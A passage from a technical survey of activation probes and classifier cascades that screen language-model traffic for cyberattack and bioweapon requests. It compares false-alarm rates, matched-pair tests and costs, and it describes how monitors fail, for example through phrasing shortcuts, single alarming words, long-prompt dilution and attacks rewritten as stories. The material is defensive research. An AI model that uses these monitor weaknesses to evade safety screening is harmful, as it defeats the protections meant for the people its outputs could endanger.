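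Letting the classifier decide alone would avoid that. The researchers average its score with the probe's because the two ranked the attack attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did, and because together they missed fewer attacks than either one alone or a pair of text classifiers.

A first stage can be even cruder. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's biology safeguards begin with a fast classifier that decides only whether content is related to biology. Such a classifier detects a concept without judging whether anyone endorses it. That is acceptable for a first stage, where a false alarm uses some computation but doesn't affect the user.

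Anthropic ran its production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges, so the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have meant refusing 110 times as much traffic as the full system flagged. A company using the probe alone would presumably have set a higher threshold and missed more attacks.

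The saving in computation also comes from the first stage. An earlier version of the cascade used a small language model there, which read all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the total computation. A probe uses almost none, and the remaining computation falls because the second stage reads 5.5% of traffic, down from about 10%. The earlier cascade used 27.8 units of computation, on a scale where the last-generation system uses 100. Applying both changes gives 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55, or 3.5, which matches the figure the researchers report.

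| System | Relative computation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving that Anthropic reports compares the last row with the second. Against the last-generation system the saving is about 29-fold.

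### The 0.05% flag rate

The table suggests that the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is not evidence that probes reduce false alarms. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 system as Anthropic first described it. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the same design for comparison, it refused 0.073%. The single exchange classifier and the cascade of two language models, neither of which uses a probe, both refused less than the final system did. Flag rates also depend on the thresholds that developers choose, which may explain the differences between 0.036% and 0.050%. The probe did clearly reduce the amount of computation needed.

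It did so without an obvious loss of security. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade of two language models. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between one and two, so the counts are too small to show which system is safer.

A flag rate is also different from a false positive rate, because some of the flags may be correct. With p for the share of exchanges that are harmful,

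flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Production traffic gives only the left side of this equation. The table below shows three ways to reach 500 flags in a million exchanges, assuming 90% recall.

| Harmful exchanges per million | True flags | False flags | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.050% | 0% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

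If harmful exchanges are rare, a flag rate of 0.05% means that the false positive rate cannot be much higher than that, which is impressive for a system that reads every exchange. Precision, however, could have almost any value. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. The two rates are close only if most of the flagged queries were harmless, which would mean that precision was low.

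### Google's probes and million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini probes for a narrower task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompt, so flagging a harmful request is correct even if Gemini refuses it. False alarms arise mainly because people who defend computer systems ask about the same subjects as people who attack them. The researchers' harmless test cases include a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a known software flaw.

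Long prompts were a separate cause of errors. The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts around a million tokens. The researchers built long test prompts by surrounding short requests with entire code libraries. A probe that averages its scores almost always missed attacks in these prompts.

A more flexible design, the attention probe, learns which tokens deserve the most weight. In its simplest form,

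score = Σ exp(q · y_j) × (v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j)

Here y_j is a processed version of the activation at token j, v gives that token's score, and q determines how heavily the score counts. Even this probe missed 88% of the long attacks. To see why, suppose exp(q · y) is 3,000 for one harmful token and 1 for every ordinary token. The harmful token gets 75% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 0.3% among a million.

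To fix this, Kramár and colleagues compute the weighted average inside a ten-token window, slide the window along the prompt, and keep the highest result. In the example, the harmful token now has 99.7% of the weight in its window, however long the prompt is. Taking the maximum over about a million windows brings back the risk of false alarms on long prompts, though averaging within each window reduces it.

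| Monitor | Harmless everyday prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

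The windowed probe catches nearly all the long attacks and flags about one harmless long prompt in 80. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts performed similarly, flagging 1.17% of harmless long prompts and missing 1.34% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

The last row of the table shows that a model reading the text can flag harmless security work more often than a probe does. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the windowed probe. It also flagged more of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, 19.67% against 11.48%. All the percentages in that test are multiples of 1/61, so it probably contained 61 conversations, of which Gemini flagged 12 and the probe 7. The sample is too small to rank the two monitors, but it shows that both often flag such conversations wrongly.

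The effect of smoothing depends heavily on the method. One of Google's comparison probes used a running average from Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 study that gives the newest token half the weight. It flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75% of the harmless security conversations. With the numbers used earlier, a spike of 12 after a run of −4s gives an average of 4 and a score of 0.98, so this smoothing barely dampens a large spike. Google trained that probe on plain averages and added the smoothing afterwards, so its results do not apply directly to Anthropic's current system.

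### A cascade with two thresholds

Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues pair the probe with a language model, an ordinary Gemini model prompted to give a verdict. Their cascade passes prompts whose probe score falls below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. The language model decides only the cases in between.

When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either did alone and cost about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

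In Google's design, if a harmless question about malware scores above the upper threshold, no language model checks it, so the false alarm stands. Skipping that check saves a little computation on obvious attacks, which is worthwhile only if enough of the highest scores are correct. In Anthropic's design, the classifier reads every exchange that could end in a refusal, though the probe's confidence still counts in the combined score. Google cannot rely on its probe alone, because it missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that an AI model had rewritten as stories.

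These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. They cannot show what happens when a model refuses, because the probes cover only what comes before the reply.

### Labels for each passage at Reflection AI

The Iris Cyber Probe does read the model's reply. Alfano and colleagues built it in November 2026 for Beam, Reflection AI's language model, to catch both harmful requests and harmful help in long sessions where the model writes code and runs commands. They wanted the score to rise when a user asks for something harmful, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if it later starts to help.

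The probe takes the 5,120 numbers in an activation from one layer of Beam and compresses them to 64. It then uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers that it carries from token to token. The updating mechanism, called a minGRU, works like this for each number in the memory:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new content

The probe uses the current token to compute both g, which lies between 0 and 1, and the new content. A running average is the special case in which g is constant. The probe learns when g should be high or low, so it can keep a record of a suspicious request over thousands of tokens and, in principle, overwrite it when the model begins to refuse.

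It learns to do so from the training labels. A language model first divides each recorded session into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. It then answers a fixed series of questions about Reflection AI's policy to decide whether each passage is harmful. A refusal after a harmful request is labelled "harmless", as is unrelated work in the same session. If the answers are inconclusive, the passage gets no label and is excluded from both the penalty and the test. The training set has about a million labelled passages from 52,387 sessions.

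On a test set of 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless passages, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful ones. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text with the same policy in its prompt, detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in separate data.

Some of that gap arises because the probe flags more readily. At these thresholds it flagged 10.83% of harmless passages, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.21%. The probe still did better in a comparison over the whole range of false positive rates up to 10%, so its readiness to flag doesn't explain the whole gap. Its advantage is in finding the harmful passages within a session. The two were closer at detecting whether a session contained any harm, with the probe catching 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 catching 92.6%.

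The comparison also favours the probe because it had trained on a million examples of this labeller's judgements, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. Any monitor would probably do worst on the doubtful passages, which were removed, so both error rates are likely to be lower than they would be in real use.

### False alarms inside harmful sessions

The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in this test set but only 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%). Three text classifiers, including Kimi K3, each flagged at most three of the same coding sessions. The text classifiers scored each session as a whole, so they had far fewer chances to raise a false alarm than a probe that scores every token.

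The text classifiers also did better on isolated questions. With stricter thresholds, set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 15 of 750 harmless security requests (2.0%), and Kimi K3 flagged one (0.13%). But the probe caught more of the harmful requests, 67.6% compared with Kimi K3's 57.6%.

The results most relevant to refusals are in an appendix. At its looser thresholds, the probe flagged 0.80% of passages in sessions that were harmless throughout and 21.0% of the harmless passages in sessions that contained some harm. Despite the careful labels, it was 26 times as likely to flag a harmless passage if the session contained harm elsewhere. The overall rate for harmless passages was 10.83%, which implies that about half of all harmless passages came from sessions with some harm and that those passages produced about 96% of the false flags.

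Some of these flags may be correct. When Alfano and colleagues read flagged passages from harmful sessions, many appeared to contain harm the labeller had missed. Other flags probably come from the memory, which may still hold traces of an earlier request. The 21% also covers defensive advice and unrelated tasks as well as refusals, so the rate for refusals alone could be higher or lower. Still, it is good evidence that a large training set with separate labels for refusals does not by itself stop a probe from reacting to harmful context.

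Of the 2,828 harmful sessions, 1,586 were first flagged during the first harmful passage, 795 after it and 279 before it. The probe raised no flag in the other 168. Under passage labels, each of the 279 early flags is a false alarm on a harmless passage, though an operator might welcome it as a warning.

### Passage labels compared with conversation labels

To find out what the passage labels contribute, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes with the same design, data and starting weights. One probe in each pair learned from passage labels, and the other from a single label for the whole session, which was "harmful" if any passage in it was. The scores below are from one pair and use a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

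| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Whole session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Two other pairs of probes, trained at different speeds, showed the same pattern. A probe trained with session labels is slightly better at detecting whether a session contains harm but far worse at locating it.

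The earlier two-coordinate example explains much of this. When whole sessions are labelled, a refusal that follows a harmful request counts as part of a harmful example, so training never penalises the probe for scoring the refusal high and may reward it for doing so. The only harmless examples are sessions without any harm, which differ from the harmful ones in topic throughout. Labelling individual passages adds the missing examples, in which the model behaves harmlessly even though the topic is harmful.

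Session labels are still the better choice for a company that wants to find suspicious accounts, because they work slightly better on whole sessions and are much cheaper to produce. They are a poor choice for deciding when to interrupt a reply, because a monitor can do very well on whole sessions, with a score of 0.958, and still be only modestly better than guessing at telling harmful help from harmless replies.

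Most comparable systems use the broader labels, according to Alfano and colleagues, who list Anthropic's probe as labelled by turn and Google's by whole conversation. OpenAI's probe, described in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (Makelov, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), also learns from labels for whole turns. It uses attention to weigh tokens, and older tokens gradually count for less. *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3* (Lubana, Watts and colleagues, October 2026) describes probes for cyber misuse built by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Like Reflection AI, Goodfire built its probes into the software that serves the model, but has not released that integration openly.

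The serving software can hold back each token until its score arrives because the probe is built into it. This causes a small delay. With 64 users at once, Beam produced 4.8% less text when the probe shared its processors and 0.6% less when the probe had its own processor. In the shared arrangement, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Traffic that nobody has labelled

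Most live exchanges never receive a label, which limits what a company can learn from them. Precision is the easiest measure to estimate. At Anthropic's flag rate, a million exchanges produce 500 flags, and reviewers could read all of them or a random sample. If they also recorded whether the model had refused, the company would know how many of the flags were for replies that were already safe.

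Recall is much harder to measure. Suppose again that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and that the system catches 90. The ten it misses are among 999,500 unflagged exchanges, so about one unflagged exchange in 100,000 is harmful. By the formula given earlier for testing false positive rates, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges for a 95% chance of finding even one harmful one. A cascade makes the problem worse because the second stage receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so its records contain no examples of the harmful exchanges that the probe misses.

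Low false positive rates are also difficult to measure on unlabelled traffic. Kramár and colleagues use random user traffic as harmless examples, which is reasonable when error rates are around 1%. At 0.05%, even a few attacks in that traffic can distort the measurement. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor catches it, correct flags make up about a fifth of the apparent false positive rate.

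Companies therefore depend on test cases they build or buy, which can be easier to classify than real traffic. Alfano and colleagues compared sessions generated by their own automated attacker with sessions from actual deployment, labelling both the same way. With the stricter thresholds, the probe detected 92.1% of the harmful generated sessions and flagged 0.21% of the harmless ones. On deployment data, it detected 72.7% of the harmful sessions and flagged 1.32% of the harmless ones, about six times the rate in the generated data.

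## Harmfulness probes tested on harmless requests about dangerous subjects

Live traffic can show how often a probe raises an alarm but seldom why. When a probe flags a harmless conversation about malware, the cause could be the subject, a single word or the user's phrasing. To separate these causes, researchers write test requests that hold one of them fixed while varying whether the user asks for something harmful.

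### How Schwarz built 450 matched pairs

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 450 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one is harmful and the other is harmless. For example, one might ask for help adapting malware to attack other people's computers, while the other asks for help analysing the same malware during an authorised investigation.

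Language models drafted the requests. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote two candidates for each of the 70 pairs in the main set, with 20 to 38 words in each request. Schwarz then reviewed the candidates, at first without seeing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful. A request counted as harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm, so dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough. The other 380 pairs form three sets for checking the result.

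The probes are mean-difference probes on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B whose refusal behaviour other developers had altered. For each request, Schwarz took the activation vectors of up to 64 tokens at one layer and kept the highest value of each entry across those tokens. The two averages came from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Hardly any of the harmless examples would therefore have involved a dangerous subject.

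Schwarz scored another 100 AdvBench requests and set the threshold at the fifth percentile of their scores, so that about 95% of the requests would score above it. This rule uses no harmless requests. Every later test used the same probe, layer and threshold.

### Results on the main 70 pairs

The first test used 320 new AdvBench requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public set of prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. All five probes separated the two groups almost perfectly, but they did much worse on the matched pairs.

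| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Harmless partners flagged, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. For Llama, flagging every request would have given almost the same result. On the three other sets of pairs, the probes flagged 84% to 100% of harmful requests and 47% to 100% of harmless ones.

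The threshold failed because the harmless partners scored far higher than the harmless prompts in the broad test. For every model, the middle 80% of the partners' scores lay entirely above the middle 80% of the XSTest scores. A threshold that separates AdvBench from everyday requests therefore separates dangerous subjects from other subjects, so it puts both members of a matched pair on the same side.

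### Why ranking within pairs does not give a usable threshold

The probes scored the harmful request in a pair higher than the harmless one in 58 of 70 pairs for Llama, 62 for Mistral 7B and 65 for each of the other three models. The activations must therefore contain some information about what the user is asking for, beyond the subject.

That information is hard to use because scores also vary from one subject to another. Suppose a request gets 4, 7 or 10 points for its subject and one more point if it is harmful. The harmless requests then score 4, 7 and 10, and their harmful partners score 5, 8 and 11. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but a threshold of 4.5, which catches all three harmful requests, also flags two of the three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 10.5 avoids flagging any harmless requests but catches only one harmful one. The harmful request scores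 higher in six of the nine possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 0.67.

Comparing two requests on the same subject cancels out what the subject adds to their scores, but an operator cannot do this because real requests don't come in matched pairs. Schwarz found some support for this explanation by re-pairing each harmful request with a random harmless one from the same broad category. For Llama, the share of pairs in which the harmful request scored higher fell from 83% to 71%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, it fell only from 93% to 88%, which could be chance.

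A better threshold helps only partly. Schwarz chose the threshold on four fifths of the matched pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. The average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. An error of 33% could mean missing a third of the harmful requests and flagging a third of the harmless ones.

Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for the combination of excellent results on broad data, a large drop on matched pairs, and errors that a new threshold cannot remove. Schwarz set the criteria in advance, with margins for statistical uncertainty, and three of the five probes met all of them. The two Qwen probes gave mixed results, so the failure is common but not universal.

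### Other probes trained on the same broad data

The mean difference is a crude method, as the earlier two-coordinate example showed, so a better one might have avoided the false alarms. Schwarz trained three other classifiers on the same 200 requests: logistic regression, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, and a small neural network. With thresholds set by the same rule, they flagged only 0% to 21% of the harmless partners, but they also caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, down from at least 92% in the broad test.

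The best of the 15 combinations of model and classifier was arguably logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B, which caught 47 of 70 harmful requests and flagged five harmless ones. Logistic regression also ranked requests better than the mean difference on all five models, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893. The near-total blocking in the main result is therefore partly due to the choice of method. Still, no combination performed nearly as well here as it did on the broad test.

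Word-counting classifiers trained on the same data did worse still. Schwarz built one from words and pairs of words and another from short runs of letters. The first classifier's AUROC fell from 0.976 on the broad test to 0.535 on the matched pairs, and the second's fell from 0.987 to 0.567. Both matched-pair scores are close to guessing. The classifiers flagged 66% and 80%, respectively, of the harmless requests in those pairs.

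Word-counting classifiers fail in the same way without using activations, so the broad training data must be a large part of the cause. A near-perfect score on the broad test also means little, since counting words is enough to get one. But the probes' AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.86 on the matched pairs are well above those of the word counters, so the activations did contribute information that word counts did not.

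### How far to trust the pairs

No second person labelled the pairs. As a partial check, Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge each of the 900 requests separately. Its judgments matched 94.2% of the labels. Removing every pair with a mismatch changed no AUROC by more than 0.023, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the result.

The matching is less reliable. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw both requests in each pair, it judged that 93% of pairs shared a topic but only 72% had a similar form. The pairs are also synthetic and concentrate on the harmless requests that are hardest for a monitor to classify. Their false positive rates are therefore more relevant to security teams and content moderators, whose everyday work resembles the harmless requests, than to a company's ordinary users.

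Some relevant facts are also outside the text. A user may claim that an investigation is authorised, but no probe can verify that from the activations. Schwarz labelled requests only by their content, and suggests that systems should get evidence of a user's role and permissions from elsewhere.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the opposite experiment in *False Sense of Security*, keeping the structure of harmful requests but removing the harm.

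Wang and colleagues' probes were support vector machines that read the last token of a request at the model's last layer. When the training and test requests came from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A word-counting classifier was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. But when the probes were trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on another, AdvBench, they classified between 0.4% and 43% of its requests as harmful.

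To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keep the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the training data. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests while keeping their meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared.

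| Model | AdvBench, harm replaced | AdvBench, also reworded | HarmBench, harm replaced | HarmBench, also reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The percentages are the shares of harmless requests that the probes flagged. HarmBench is another public collection of harmful requests. The probes had evidently learned to recognise the typical phrasing of a harmful request. Their harmless training examples came from general collections such as Alpaca, whose instructions have a different style, so phrasing predicted the label about as well as meaning did.

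Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly detect shallow patterns rather than harmfulness. Their experiments support this only for probes trained on harmful and harmless examples that differ in style. The comparison also omits harmful requests reworded by GPT-4o in the same way. If rewording lowers the scores of harmful requests too, some of the recovery in the table reflects a general drop in scores rather than a better separation of harmful from harmless requests.

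### Alarming words in harmless requests

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on the harmless prompts in XSTest and reported false positive rates of 40% to 80%. Schwarz used the same kind of prompts and found rates of 0% to 1.2%, or at most three of 250. The two studies differ in training data, layer, read position and threshold, and neither shows which of these differences explain the gap.

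The lower figure is evidence that a dangerous-sounding word need not set off a probe, but only weak evidence that the probe distinguishes harmful from harmless intentions, because the word-counting classifiers in the same study flagged only 0.8% and 4.8% of XSTest. They may have flagged so few prompts because AdvBench consists of commands, while most XSTest prompts are questions. A probe or word counter that had learned the style of AdvBench instead of harmful intent would then also flag few XSTest prompts.

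A single word can change a probe's classification. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for weaknesses in their probe, which detects high-stakes conversations. In one prompt, a user had gone through the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether this was "extremely wrong". The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency".

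Only one word changed, so that word clearly caused the false alarm, but the example doesn't show how common such alarms are. It occurred even though the developers had already filtered their training data to remove texts dominated by telltale words. Words can also lower the score when it should be high. McKenzie and colleagues report that the probe could fail on a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering", and that it gave lower scores to a request for ways to harass people when that request followed one for a Barcelona itinerary.

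Monitors that read the text also miss many high-stakes cases. At a 1% false positive rate, the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 55% of them, compared with 43% for their best probe.

### Training on the missing distinction

If the broad training data cause the false alarms, training on harmless requests about dangerous subjects should reduce them. Schwarz tested this on the three smaller models by training classifiers on some of the matched pairs and testing them on others. The AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. With a threshold also chosen on the training pairs, the average of the two error rates fell to between 4% and 11%. Classifiers trained on the main set also reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on 337 pairs from two of the other sets.

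A word-counting classifier trained on the same pairs also recovered, reaching an AUROC of 0.955 on the main set, so these figures do not settle the matter in favour of better data. Adding the probe's predictions to a text-based classifier brought no measurable improvement. Language models wrote both halves of every pair and apparently left clues in the wording. The recovery shows that a classifier can learn to separate these pairs, but not how much of the success comes from the model's representation of harm, or how well such a classifier would do on requests that real people write.

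A fairer test uses training data from outside the matched pairs. Schwarz collected 4,082 other requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and used about three quarters of them to fit a whitened mean difference, whose weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of harmful and harmless requests, and Σ measures how much activations vary within each group. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions along which requests with the same label vary a lot, such as those that reflect the request's subject. The threshold was again the fifth percentile of harmful requests' scores, this time calculated on the remaining requests.

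| Model | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Harmless partners flagged, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 11 |

For Llama, false alarms fell from 69 to 18, and recall barely dropped. On the other three sets of pairs, these probes caught 81% to 91% of harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of harmless ones. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the false alarms are largely avoidable. It doesn't show which change helped, because Schwarz also changed the training data, the layer, the prompt format and the way of combining tokens. The result may also be inflated, because Schwarz chose the method already knowing that it ranked the matched pairs well.

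The remaining false alarms are far too common for a probe that blocks requests by itself. They would also have been hard to predict from the data used to set the thresholds, where each of these probes flagged one of 479 harmless requests (0.2%). At the same thresholds, the probes flagged 16% to 26% of the harmless requests in the main matched pairs.

An operator who can label some real traffic may not need thousands of examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would run noticeably improved its AUROC. With more examples, the probe outperformed their best prompted language model. They did not test whether this reduced false alarms on harmless requests that share a subject with harmful ones, but it takes little labelling and trains the probe on the kind of harmless requests it will be run on.

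### Requiring more evidence before an alarm

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that training data are only part of the problem. They point out that Anthropic's earlier probe still raised false alarms over scientific terms despite training on plenty of harmless scientific text. They attribute this to the probe's training method, which concentrates on the few highest-scoring places in an exchange.

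Their probe keeps the sliding windows of 16 tokens that Cunningham and colleagues introduced. During training, however, it takes the eight windows with the highest averages and bases its verdict on the mean of the eight:

exchange total = (sum of the 8 highest window averages) / 8

For harmless exchanges, the researchers add a penalty that grows as the window averages vary more, with high-scoring windows counting most. This makes the probe less likely to score one passage of a harmless conversation much higher than the rest. They omit the penalty for harmful exchanges, where a short request may be the only harmful part. They found that applying it to those exchanges made detection worse.

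The eight windows can all come from the same part of the conversation. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single token appears in up to 16 of them. All of the top eight can contain the same spike, so the rule protects against it no better than the sliding average does. The rule does lower the total for a high-scoring passage that is only slightly longer.

He et al. tested the probe on biology with a version of AUROC that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lowest rates. A perfect probe scores 100% and guessing scores about 2%.

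| Model | Earlier sliding-window probe | Top eight windows | Top eight windows and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.9% | 77.7% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 82.9% | 84.6% |

Most of the gain came from using eight windows. On Llama, the final probe matched the 82.4% score of a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned as a classifier.

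These figures average two test sets of very different difficulty. On Llama, the probe scored 96.0% when the harmless examples were general conversations and 68.3% when both the harmful and the harmless examples were about biology. A probe that still relied partly on subject matter would be expected to show such a gap, but the harmful examples also differed between the two sets, so subject matter may not explain all of it.

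To isolate the effect of alarming words, He and colleagues took 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model put them into innocent settings such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors. They kept the 448 prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent. All the probes and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these than on the standard tests. The new probe's large gain over the earlier sliding-window probe on the standard tests shrank to 1.5 percentage points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 points on Qwen3, and a different probe did better than both.

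The earlier probe flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for a fictional disease, and the new one did not. But most of the probes wrongly flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, and the researchers count these cases among their own method's failures. They also report that the method does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Requiring more evidence can filter out a passing mention of a dangerous subject, but it helps less when a microbiologist discusses such a subject throughout a conversation.

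### Asking the model a question before reading the activations

Another remedy is to ask the model about the distinction before the probe reads its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, call this prompted probing. They gave GPT-4o a passage followed by a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passage contained violence. A probe then read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. They found that this worked better than ordinary probing, especially with few training examples or when the test passages differed from the training ones.

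The wording of the question affects false alarms. In one example, a user asks for a story in which one Harry Potter character stabs another, and the model refuses. If the question is whether the passage contains violence, "yes" is a reasonable answer even though the model refused. An operator who wants to ignore refusals would have to ask instead whether the assistant provided the violent content, and label the training examples to match.

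David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the added question helps. They appended about 29 tokens to the user's request, read the activations at the end, and then discarded the addition so that it could not affect the reply. The model reuses its earlier work on the request, so this takes much less computation than processing the conversation again. They trained each probe on all but one of 13 public datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

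One version of the addition told the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. Another told it to classify the input as A or B, without explaining either label. A third told it only to read the message carefully. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from a probe with no addition.

| Addition | Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
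| Read carefully | AUROC | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | AUROC | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | AUROC | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Read carefully | Recall at 1% false positives | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | Recall at 1% false positives | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | Recall at 1% false positives | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

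On AUROC, the meaningless labels did about as well as the real ones, which suggests that asking the model to classify anything makes its activations easier to separate. At a 1% false positive rate, naming the real classes mattered much more for Llama and somewhat more for Gemma.

David and Fomin found a possible reason for the gains in Gemma. With nothing added to the inputs, the direction from harmless to malicious inputs differed between datasets, with an average cosine of 0.18. Adding a request to classify raised the average to 0.90, so a direction learned from some datasets worked much better on the others. Llama's and Qwen's directions already worked well across datasets, which fits Qwen's small gains but doesn't explain Llama's larger ones.

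Even with the best wording, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was only about 51% for Llama, 35% for Qwen and 42% for Gemma. The harmless inputs used to calculate that false positive rate were mostly general chat and everyday instructions, not requests about the same subjects as the malicious ones. As with Schwarz's whitened probes, the false positive rate could be much higher for users who work with dangerous subjects.

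## Harmfulness probes compared with the model's own refusals

A safety-trained model already refuses many harmful requests, and a probe that flags those same requests prevents no harm. A probe that blocks requests is therefore worth its false alarms only if it also catches harmful requests that the model would have answered. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how much probes add to a model's own refusals, and in both the probes added far less than one would expect from their scores on standard tests.

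### Judging a request and planning a refusal

Mishra and colleagues treat a probe's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

A harmfulness probe's score can depend on both the model's judgment of the request and its tendency to refuse. The judgment reflects features that bear on harm, such as the request's topic and the act it asks for. A probe that relies heavily on the tendency to refuse can look accurate, because safety-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests. But its score drops when new wording makes the model willing to answer a harmful request, and rises when the model is about to refuse a harmless one. Mishra and colleagues call a score faithful if it depends mainly on the judgment.

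Nobody can calculate a and b directly, since the plan depends on many of the same features as the judgment. To separate harm from refusal, the researchers used prompts on which models disagree. For two models, A and B, they kept only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. They measured how well A's score separates the prompts A refused from the ones it answered, did the same for B, and combined the results:

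disagreement statistic = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

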